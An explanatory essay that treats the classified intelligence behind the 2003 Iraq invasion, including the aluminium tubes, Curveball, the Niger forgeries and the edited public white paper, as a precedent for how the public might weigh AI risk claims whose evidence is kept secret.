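# Classified intelligence as a precedent for AI risk claims whose evidence is withheld

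## What does it mean to ask people to believe a threat on secret evidence?

Governments sometimes defend a decision with intelligence that the public may not read. Officials say that a danger is real but that revealing the evidence would do harm, and they ask legislators or voters to decide without it. The best-known modern case is Iraq. In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was pursuing a nuclear one, and much of their evidence was secret. They and some allies invaded in March 2003, and the stockpiles turned out not to exist. AI companies, groups that test AI and governments that monitor it now make some claims of danger in a similar way, so the Iraq record is relevant to people who must decide how far to believe them.

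*Withheld evidence* is evidence that someone making a claim says exists but does not show to the people they want to convince. The term *classified information* is narrower and covers only government information whose disclosure to people without clearance is restricted by law or official order. A company's unpublished test results, for example, can be withheld without being classified. The difference matters in practice because written rules govern who may classify information, for what reasons and for how long, while a company may have no such rules for what it withholds.

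### Why the evidence stays secret

President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American rules for classifying information. An official may classify information only after deciding that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including military plans and foreign relations.

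Officials who ask people to trust secret evidence usually give one of two reasons for withholding it. The first is that they must protect sources and methods. An intercepted conversation stops being a source once the speakers learn that someone is listening, and revealing a detail that only four people knew can get an informant killed. The second is that the content itself could do harm. The order covers information about producing weapons of mass destruction and about the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and a working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous to publish whoever supplied it. Writers on technology risk call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Classification under the order normally lasts ten years, or up to twenty-five for more sensitive material, but the identity of a human source and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction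 can stay secret for longer.

Outsiders find a claim harder to judge when its sources are secret than when only its dangerous content is withheld. A sceptic would judge a report by who said it, how they knew and what they stood to gain, and protecting a source means withholding those facts. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous procedure can still describe who ran the experiment, how many times and with what controls.

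The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. It also forbids classification when they significantly doubt the need for secrecy. But enforcing these limits depends mostly on insiders. The order encourages "authorized holders", who already have the document, to challenge improper secrecy. An outsider can ask for a declassification review and appeal a refusal to a panel, but the panel's members are government officials, and an agency head who loses there can appeal to the President while the information stays secret.

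### Who may read it

To read classified information in the American executive branch, a person needs a security clearance (a favourable finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at the top secret level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). Secret evidence can therefore have many readers, but none of them may discuss it with the public.

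The President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and presidentially appointed federal judges need no security clearance. Members of Congress still need a reason to see a particular file, and a committee seat is the most reliable one. The executive branch usually reports intelligence activities to the House and Senate intelligence committees. When a covert operation is urgent or extremely sensitive, it may instead tell only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on the two committees. For other intelligence that is urgent or extremely sensitive, custom allows it to tell only the four committee leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

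A House member who is not on the intelligence committee is in a weaker position. She has to apply to the committee's chair, who consults the senior member of the other party and may then refuse, offer a briefing instead of the documents, or grant partial or full access. The executive branch can ask the committee to limit that access. The committee also decides whether she may take notes or bring a cleared aide. (Under the House Armed Services Committee's rules, any member who asks and has a need to know is entitled to access.) Each representative may have at most two cleared staff, and neither may hold access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category that covers intelligence sources and methods. A legislator who wants expert help in working out where a claim came from must therefore find it outside her own office. Before reading anything, she must also swear not to disclose it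 without the House's authority, so she cannot freely explain to her voters a vote based on what she learned.

Federal judges may see the classified information they need to decide a case, but magistrate judges and law clerks must obtain clearances, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) explains the 1980 statute that governs classified information in criminal trials. Defence lawyers generally need clearances, but jurors do not. A judge may let the government replace secret material with a neutrally worded summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. If the judge rejects the summary and the government still refuses to disclose the material, the judge must dismiss the indictment or grant other relief, such as dismissing particular charges.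 In civil suits the state secrets privilege applies instead, and if a court upholds it, the evidence is excluded entirely.

Under the criminal rule, a prosecutor who insists on secrecy may lose the case as a result, but an official who uses secret evidence to argue for a war faces no comparable penalty when making the argument.

In Britain, access to secret intelligence is more concentrated among ministers. The intelligence agencies answer to ministers, who read joint assessments produced by the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials in the Cabinet Office. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from the two houses. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the Prime Minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them, but ministers can withhold some information from them, and the Prime Minister can keep passages out of their published reports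 if publication would harm the agencies' work. Other members of Parliament have no routine access. The same Act lets a civil court hear secret material in a closed session without one of the parties or that party's own lawyers, while a security-cleared "special advocate" argues for the absent party.

The public in both countries sees what the government releases and, occasionally, what somebody leaks. The government that makes a claim also decides which pages to publish and when, which gives it a good deal of power over the argument.

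### What an intelligence estimate contains

The American document at the centre of the Iraq argument was a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment of a question. The agencies issued the one on Iraq's weapons ("the 2002 estimate") in October 2002, days before Congress voted on authorizing force. It was top secret and 92 pages long. The White House made much of it public in July 2003, months after the fall of Baghdad. *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, an article by Brooks Jackson for the fact-checking project FactCheck.org, quotes enough of the estimate to show how the parts of such a document fit together.

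The key judgments, a short list of main conclusions, come at the front. One was that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade".

A dissent is one agency's recorded disagreement with a joint judgment. Iraq had bought some aluminium tubes, and most of the agencies thought they were parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department's technical experts thought the tubes were more likely meant for rocket launchers. The State Department's analysts dissented more broadly. They accepted that Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort but saw no "compelling case" for an integrated and comprehensive programme. A dissent can come from the people who know the subject best, so the number of agencies on each side is a poor measure of how seriously to take it.

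A confidence level describes how well supported a judgment is, separate from how probable the event is. People outside the trade often confuse the two. The agencies other than the State Department had "moderate confidence" that Iraq was "likely" to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. "Likely" was their estimate of the probability, and "moderate confidence" described how well the evidence supported that estimate. If two weather forecasters both put the chance of frost at 70 per cent, one from fifty years of local records and the other from a single thermometer, one more warm reading should barely change the first forecaster's estimate but should change the second's a good deal.

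A speaker who describes a classified estimate in public can easily repeat its judgment but leave out the "probably", the "moderate" confidence rating and an agency's dissent. Listeners who cannot read the original have no way to notice.

### Existence, support and action

Someone who says "If you could see what I have seen, you would agree" is claiming that the evidence exists, that it supports the conclusion, and that the conclusion supports the proposed action. An audience that cannot inspect the evidence tends to settle all three claims at once by deciding whether it trusts the speaker.

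The aluminium tubes show how badly that can go. Iraq had bought them, so a citizen who demanded proof that the government was not inventing its evidence could have seen a photograph of a tube, accepted it as proof, and still held the wrong belief about Iraq.

The agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for, and so about whether the evidence supported the claim. Outsiders have the least to go on here, because answering the question takes both the file and some knowledge of centrifuges. When a legislator with access assures the public that she has seen the intelligence, her word is good evidence that it exists but much weaker evidence that the analysts read it correctly, unless she can check their engineering. Evidence that an official is honest doesn't resolve this, because an honest official can pass on a mistaken inference in good faith.

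Whether an Iraqi weapons programme justified an invasion was a separate question. Anyone could assess much of what mattered to it, including the likely toll of a war, the alternatives, and Iraq's past behaviour. A citizen could accept every key judgment and still oppose the war without claiming to know better than the analysts. Yet secrecy can also hide reasons against an action. According to Jackson, senior intelligence officials agreed that Saddam Hussein would not give such weapons to terrorists unless attacked. That judgment counts against attacking him, even for someone who was sure the weapons were real.

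Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said that reading the whole estimate led him to vote against the war. He described it as "pocked with dissent, conditions, [and] minority opinions". But secrecy alone may not explain the outcome of the vote. Graham was one of the few who disbelieved the estimate's conclusions, and Jackson doubts that reading it in full would clearly have changed the minds of many of Graham's colleagues.

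### The parallel with AI

AI safety organizations, including developers' own safety teams, outside evaluators, research non-profits and advocacy groups, similarly sometimes ask people to believe that a system can do something dangerous while keeping some of the evidence private. Governments are now building secrecy into their own assessments. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency makes that designation. Under the voluntary scheme, developers give the government access to such models 30 days before releasing them to anyone else, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity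 directives* (2026). The public could learn that a model has crossed the threshold without learning what the test measured or where the threshold lies. It would then face the same separate questions as over Iraq: whether a test produced the reported result, whether that result shows a real danger, and whether the danger warrants the proposed restriction.

Some people who work on AI risk already draw the comparison with Iraq. In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a forum post, Buck Shlegeris (2025) says he is no expert and attributes the administration's error about the weapons to some mix of confirmation bias and political pressure. He adds that people outside the administration deferred to it too much, and mentions only in a parenthesis that a substantial part of its evidence was classified. His stated lessons are about crises and political factions. He argues that the attacks of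 11 September 2001 gave one faction power over its rivals, and that the judgment of elites drove the response more than public demand did. An AI disaster short of human extinction might similarly empower people who worry mostly about an AI takeover, and they might choose bad policies or carry them out badly. He does not discuss how much deference would have been right in 2002, or how someone without a clearance could have worked that out.

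## What was the secret evidence on Iraq's weapons, and why was it wrong?

How much the public should have deferred in 2002 depends partly on what the secret file contained, and much of that is now known. President George W. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission and gave it access to every document the agencies had used in judging Iraq's weapons. Its *Case Study: Iraq* (2005) compared the 2002 estimate with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion. The group had about 1,500 members, according to the National Security Archive, a research organization that publishes declassified documents.

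| Subject | What the agencies concluded in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme (moderate confidence) and would probably have a weapon within the decade | Iraq ended the programme in 1991, and its ability to restart it decayed afterwards |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons (high confidence) and mobile plants for making more | Iraq apparently destroyed its weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War and had no mobile plants |
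| Chemical | Iraq had chemical agents (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 tonnes, and was making more | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Delivery | Iraq was building drones, probably to spread biological agents, and missiles that broke the UN's range limit | The drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare; the missiles did break the limit |

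So the agencies were right about the missiles' range and wrong about almost everything that mattered more.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and a shipment seized abroad gave them samples to examine. CIA analysts thought the tubes were centrifuge parts because the alloy, dimensions, cost and tight manufacturing tolerances all seemed far beyond what a rocket needed. Analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons, agreed that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, which made the CIA more confident.

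The specialists were wrong about rockets, their own subject. Iraq already had an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, made from tubes of the same alloy with exactly the same dimensions, and it had declared this use of the alloy to international inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had circulated the measurements within the government in August 2001, but the Center's two main rocket analysts told the Commission that they hadn't known them. The Nasser was probably a copy of an Italian rocket, so a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications for comparison. The CIA turned him down in early September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

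The price Iraq paid was also weak evidence. Analysts thought that paying up to $17.50 a tube showed how badly Iraq wanted the tubes, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube, even without the tight tolerances.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made with tubes of that width could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to produce one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country pursuing a bomb had ever run centrifuges on that scale. The State Department's analysts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also thought rockets were the more likely use.

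Yet the Energy Department joined the majority in judging that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on evidence other than the tubes, such as attempts to buy magnets and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA would not have reached the same judgment without the tubes, and gave the uranium reports little weight. A reader who saw that "most agencies" agreed could easily have missed that they agreed for incompatible reasons.

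The Iraq Survey Group did find some oddities in the rocket explanation. Iraq had previously used lower-quality tubes, and accepted some again just before the war, so it was unclear why its engineers had asked for such precision. The Group's explanation was that the engineers worked for a demanding boss, had no time to find out why their rockets were inaccurate, and tightened the specifications hoping this would help. An analyst in Washington could hardly have known that, but she could have looked up the dimensions of the Nasser 81.

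### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq had biological weapons rested almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who was seeking asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He described mobile plants, hidden from inspectors, that produced biological agents. Largely because of his account, US intelligence agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to writing in October 2002 that it "has" them.

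The foreign service would not let the Americans interview him, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's human-intelligence officers did not try to establish whether he was honest. They considered themselves a "conduit" and left that judgment to analysts, who could check little beyond whether his story made technical sense. It did, and American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work. But a chemical engineer might well be able to describe a workable plant that nobody had built. The agencies called him "credible" in the estimate, which anyone outside intelligence work would have taken to mean that he was trustworthy. The Commission concluded that the agencies apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible.

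People who had met Curveball or dealt with his handlers had doubts much earlier. An American official who saw him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service handling him had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the route supposedly taken by the trailers he described. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball told him over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up, and that the service would deny this if asked officially.

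At a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002, an operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the agency shouldn't rely on him. The analyst who specialized in Iraq's biological weapons replied that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. Her view prevailed, and the official who had called the meeting later said he looked to her for answers because she was the "master" of the case. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims before the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 without having heard about the doubts. The division chief says he warned both the CIA's director, George Tenet, and its deputy director, John McLaughlin. Tenet denies it, and McLaughlin says he remembers no such warning. The Commission was confident that some version of the doubts had reached McLaughlin, but could not establish how complete it was.

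After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. He also claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in person in March 2004 and formally withdrew his reports that May.

In the estimate, the agencies attributed their claim about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". There were three besides Curveball, and each had supplied a single report. One took back his story in October 2003. Another had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency declared him a fabricator in a May 2002 notice but did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The third passed on information from someone the Americans could not identify.

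### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. One contained what the service described as the verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons. The agencies wrote in the estimate that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium ore and yellowcake, a lightly processed form of uranium.

The reports were based on forged documents. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Others gave officials the wrong titles or cited an outdated law. The State Department's analysts dissented in the estimate and called the claim "highly dubious", as Kerr recounts in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). He adds that an international consortium controlled Niger's uranium industry, which made a secret sale unlikely.

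The CIA had made one attempt to check the story, and what it learned could support either side. In February 2002 it sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister there told him that he knew of no such contract, but also recalled an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to talk about "expanding commercial relations", which he had taken to mean uranium.

An Italian journalist gave the documents to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, a few days after the agencies finished the estimate. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and meanwhile kept telling officials that Iraq was seeking African uranium. Bush repeated the allegation in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government. IAEA staff recognized the documents as forgeries as soon as they examined them. The IAEA's director told the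 Security Council they were forged on 7 March, and the CIA agreed four days later, less than two weeks before the invasion.

Although the Niger story became notorious, it had little influence on the estimate. The agencies left it out of the key judgments, and only the Energy Department gave it much weight. The main nuclear argument depended on the tubes, so someone who correctly guessed in 2002 that the uranium deal was a hoax would not have refuted it. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It found one offer of uranium, from a Ugandan businessman, which the Iraqis appear to have refused because of sanctions.

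### Trucks in satellite photographs

The case that Iraq had chemical weapons relied mainly on satellite images. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material in and out of about eleven Iraqi sites, including ammunition depots. Some were "Samarra-type" tankers, a distinctive model that had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s, and analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical munitions. Because there were so many shipments, they inferred that the army already had these weapons in its supply system, and therefore that Iraq must have resumed production within the past year.

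The conclusion depended on what the tankers were for, and they could equally have been supplying water or standing by to put out fires. The apparent increase in traffic was also doubtful. The Commission thought analysts may have been seeing more trucks simply because they had more photographs. The United States had expanded its satellite coverage in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice the new activity. Before then, it had not regularly photographed Al Musayyib, one of the most suspicious sites, so analysts had no earlier level of traffic there to compare with. Some didn't know how much the coverage had changed.

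The trucks caused no dispute like the one over the tubes, but intelligence reports showed how little anyone knew about Iraq's chemical weapons. In a September 2002 study for military planners, the Defense Intelligence Agency noted that it had no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling them, according to the National Security Archive. The agency still believed that Iraq had kept the equipment and expertise to restart production. In a follow-up paper that November, the intelligence agencies admitted that they had "almost no information on the size, composition, or location" of the stockpile, yet two months later they repeated their estimate of 100 to 500 tonnes. They had based that figure mostly on gaps in Iraq's old accounts and on how much it could have made with missing ingredients. After the war, government imagery analysts re-examined Al Musayyib using site inspections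 and interviews, and concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

### How the errors compounded

The Commission called the reasoning about the trucks "layering", meaning that analysts built one judgment on another without accounting for the uncertainty in the earlier one. Suppose an analyst thought it 80 per cent likely that the trucks carried chemical weapons, 80 per cent likely that, if so, the army had them in its supply system, and 80 per cent likely that, if both were true, Iraq had resumed production. The chance that all three were true would be about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Other evidence might raise that figure, but an analyst who treated each step as settled before taking the next would feel far surer than the trucks alone could justify.

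Analysts also layered judgments about one kind of weapon on judgments about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. His invented laboratories therefore supported the estimate's main conclusions on both biological and chemical weapons, though he was a source only on the biological ones.

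Repetition made the evidence look broader than it was. The President received short daily articles on intelligence, and several drawn from the same source could seem to confirm one another independently. Analysts often could not tell from CIA reports whether a series came from one informant or several. Friendly governments shared reports but concealed who had supplied them, so several governments could rely on the same person without knowing it. The Commission thought this partly explained why so many Western services agreed.

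Analysts also read missing evidence as proof of concealment. They dismissed Iraq's explanation of the tubes as a cover story. A CIA memorandum cited "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors as a sign that the mobile plants were "well hidden". The analysts had some excuse, because Iraq had concealed a large nuclear programme before 1991, and the agencies had been embarrassed to discover how badly they had underestimated it. If Iraq was good at hiding things, an unsuccessful search was only weak evidence that there was nothing to find, but it could not be evidence that the plants existed. If finding the plants would have made analysts more confident that they existed, failing to find them should have made analysts at least slightly less confident.

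The agencies were asked for the estimate on 9 September 2002 and finished it in early October, although the work normally takes several months. But the Commission concluded that the deadline had not substantially affected the judgments. That seems right for the main errors, since the dispute about the tubes was more than a year old by then and Curveball's reports had been circulating since 2000. More time would have helped only if the agencies had used it to reopen those questions.

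### Did politicians bend the intelligence?

The Commission called the episode a major intelligence failure and blamed poor collection and analysis. It found no evidence of political pressure on the assessments, and every analyst it asked denied having changed a judgment because of such pressure. The Senate intelligence committee had reached the same conclusion in July 2004. According to Kerr, three Democratic senators on the committee disagreed, arguing that administration officials had pressured analysts by announcing conclusions before the estimate existed and by repeatedly asking them to revise their work.

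Some of the Commission's own evidence supports the critics. The Energy Department's analyst denied that anyone had pressured his department, but admitted that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. A former senior intelligence officer said that the department's position "made sense politically but not substantively". Other analysts said that the approaching war had led them to assume the worst, because American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had. They did not explain this to the estimate's readers. Analysts can behave this way without being ordered to, so asking them whether anyone pressured them is a poor test of whether the coming war affected what they wrote.

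Still, the agencies had thought throughout the 1990s that Iraq was hiding weapons, and they began to raise their assessment of the biological threat in 2000, before Bush took office. Pressure from his administration therefore cannot explain where the mistaken belief came from. More plausibly, the political climate made that belief harder to question.

A British committee chaired by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, published its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* in July 2004. The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion in the intelligence assessments and no sign that officials had slanted them to suit policy. But it found that checks after the war had cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources and their reports. It disagreed with American investigators about the British claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, which it considered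 well founded on the intelligence available at the time, some of which was separate from the forged documents.

Critics also fault the American inquiries for what they left out. The Commission had no authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence, and the Senate committee postponed much of that subject to a second phase. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, published at Duck of Minerva, argues that analysts' errors cannot be blamed for the decision to invade. The timing supports this. Vice President Dick Cheney was already asserting that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the estimate was complete, and Congress, rather than the administration, had asked for the estimate. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, also thought that the administration had made up its mind and that new information would not have changed it, according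 to E-International Relations' *Why Did 'Intelligence' Fail Britain and America in Iraq?*. Better analysis might therefore not have prevented the war, though this does not excuse the agencies' analysis.

### Was the conclusion reasonable anyway?

Jervis nevertheless partly defended the analysts in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), his review of the official inquiries, and in a later book. He thought the investigators had relied too much on hindsight and had assumed that a wrong answer must have come from unreasonable thinking. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors, and the simplest explanation was that he still had something to hide. In Jervis's view, the agencies' main fault was excessive certainty, and better analysis would have made them less certain without leading them to the opposite conclusion.

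Much of this is persuasive for chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had secretly destroyed his stocks in 1991 and then left others unsure whether he still had any, partly because he feared looking weak to Iran. Only a handful of people knew, and his own senior officers were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. Some commanders apparently continued to believe that he had kept a few in reserve. The Commission itself described the belief that Iraq retained a chemical weapons capability as "in many ways, the only sensible conclusion".

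Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, was much harsher, calling the assessments "unreasonable and largely unsupported by the available evidence" in a statement quoted in the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004). On the nuclear question, his argument is the stronger one. As late as December 2000, the agencies had seen no major steps towards rebuilding the programme. They changed their minds because of the tubes. A general suspicion of Saddam cannot justify getting a rocket's dimensions wrong, because what the tubes were best suited for was a technical question that the agencies could have answered correctly at the time. The Energy Department's experts did so with the same samples.

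Even where the suspicion was reasonable, the analysts never tested it against the main alternative, that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. In twelve years the agencies did not produce a single paper on that possibility. The National Intelligence Officer for the region said it would have been very difficult to publish the idea, even as an exercise in arguing the other side. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to treat their reports as disinformation. Jervis may be right that a fair comparison would still have favoured the view that Iraq was hiding weapons, but without making one, the analysts had little basis for claiming "high confidence".

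Excessive certainty was also a serious fault. A policymaker could have many reasons to suspect Saddam without reading any secret reports, but the agencies could add an honest account of how much they knew. They did admit in the estimate that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 war, but only on page 13, after twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding it.

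## How did the public version differ from the secret one?

The agencies recorded at least some of their uncertainty in the 2002 estimate, which the public could not read. Instead, the CIA released an unclassified paper, often called the white paper, about a week before Congress was due to vote. The white paper had begun as a separate project, although it looked like a summary of the estimate with the secrets taken out. The National Security Council had asked in May 2002 for a public paper on Iraq's weapons, and a draft existed by July, according to the National Security Archive, two months before senators asked for an estimate. Officials later decided that the draft needed a proper summary, so they adapted the estimate's key judgments.

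Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two texts in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). Apart from changes that presumably protected sources and methods, they found that the edits made the agencies look more confident and more united than they were, and made Iraq look more dangerous to the United States. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) includes a similar comparison. Some of the differences were these ("BW" means biological warfare):

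| Subject | The secret estimate | The public version |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents", for use "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including" the same four |
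| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500, much of it added in the last year | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Drones | Probably for delivering biological agents; the Air Force's intelligence director disagreed | "Most analysts" thought they were probably for delivering biological agents |

The editors removed the words "we judge" and "we assess" from five key findings in the public version. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported the Senate committee's conclusion that, by removing such caveats, the agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public". Yet those particular words probably made little difference. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and a reader who saw "we judge" would still have believed it. The editors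 also added a hedge, "probably", before the list of chemical agents, which Mathews and Miller leave out of their quotation.

The public lost more when officials cut admissions about the evidence itself. They dropped the sentence about the chemical stockpile and another admitting that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. They also dropped the table of confidence levels, which the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces. The agencies had low confidence in their ability to say when Saddam would use his weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, or whether in desperation he would share them with al-Qaeda. Voters would have learned from the table how little the agencies knew about Saddam's intentions, which mattered at least as much as the stockpiles to a decision about war. Publishing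 it would not have corrected the error about the stockpiles, though, and might have entrenched it.

The public version reduced dissents to phrases such as "most analysts" and named no dissenting agency. On the aluminium tubes, readers learned only that "most intelligence specialists" thought they were for centrifuges and that some thought they were for conventional weapons. Even the secret text's "most agencies" was generous. The majority consisted of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the government's imagery agency, and the last two collect intercepts and satellite pictures rather than weighing all the evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the four agencies that do weigh all of it had split two against two. Changing "agencies" to "specialists" was more misleading still, because it suggested that most centrifuge experts agreed, when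 the government's own centrifuge experts were in the minority. The public version also left out the Air Force's doubts about the drones, although its intelligence staff had the main responsibility for analysing such aircraft and turned out to be right.

Somebody also added the words about the US homeland. Neither George Tenet nor Stu Cohen, who oversaw the estimate, could tell the Senate committee who had added them, an aide told the Los Angeles Times. In the estimate, the agencies said they thought Saddam was holding back from attacks on American soil for the time being, for fear of giving Washington a stronger case for war. They expected him to try such attacks if he feared for his regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. The public version left this out, so readers learned that Iraq might use biological weapons in America but not that the agencies thought an invasion would make this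 more likely.

Mathews and Miller list several cuts that made Iraq look less dangerous. Officials left out a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents, a reference to activity at suspect nuclear sites, and secret reports that Iraq had covertly bought chemicals and equipment for making weapons. They also changed "100 to 500 tonnes" to "a few hundred", which removed the alarming upper figure and the claim that much of the stock was new. Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, was therefore wrong to say that the changes "broke all in one direction", though that was nearly true of the changes to how certain the agencies sounded.

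### Could the agencies have published their doubts?

The official in charge of the public version gave the Senate Intelligence Committee a mundane explanation for the missing caveats. In May 2002 he had told the drafter to avoid "we" because nobody yet knew whose name the paper would carry. The timing supports his account, since the estimate did not exist until months later. But a public paper on Iraq that the agencies issued in 1998 used "we" only once and still expressed doubt with words such as "apparently" and "probably". His instruction can explain why "we" was removed, but not why the drafter didn't use other words to express doubt.

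Officials gave a security reason for leaving out the dissents. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, they said, it could use rockets as a cover story. But they weakened this argument by writing in the same paper that some analysts thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and Iraq had already declared such a use of the alloy to inspectors. They withheld only the fact that the sceptics included the Energy Department, which was the detail American readers most needed.

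Officials had a better reason for leaving out their assessment of Saddam's intentions. One official said that publishing it would have meant "telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". Admitting ignorance can also help an adversary. If Iraq had been hiding chemical weapons, it would have benefited from learning how little the Americans knew about them. Officials also argued that the public paper was supposed to cover only which weapons Iraq had, not how it might use them, but the words added about the homeland went beyond that limit.

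A sentence such as "the Energy Department disagrees" reveals nothing about an informant, a wiretap or a satellite, and neither does "moderate confidence". Secrecy meant to protect the agencies' sources and methods also hid the extent of their doubts. In July 2003 the White House released parts of the dissents (National Security Archive, 2006). There was less need by then to keep Saddam guessing, so the release does not prove that officials could safely have published everything the previous October. It does suggest that the dissents contained little that could expose a source, since an informant may need protection long after a government falls.

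### Doubts lost at each step

The secret estimate's key judgments had already left out some doubts before anyone began to prepare a public text. They state flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", and CIA analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the sentence should have had a caveat. A State Department analyst said that with more time the agencies could have made the key judgments better reflect "what was in the back of the book". He added that many readers read only the key judgments.

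Politicians then left out more of the agencies' judgments. On 7 October 2002 President Bush spoke of "clear evidence of peril" and of a smoking gun that could take the form of a mushroom cloud. In *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*, Senator Ron Wyden complained that a listener would infer that Iraq had nuclear weapons or soon would. The agencies had judged that Iraq had neither a weapon nor enough material to make one, and that it would probably need years to build one without material from abroad.

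### The British dossier and the 45 minutes

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002, with a foreword by Prime Minister Tony Blair. Its most memorable claim was that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. This came from a report by MI6, the foreign intelligence service, quoting a senior Iraqi officer who had said that moving such munitions into place for an attack took 20 minutes on average and 45 at most, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee (2003). British analysts did not know which munitions he meant or where they were, but assumed they were battlefield weapons, which Iraqi security units would hand to the army from stores near the front.

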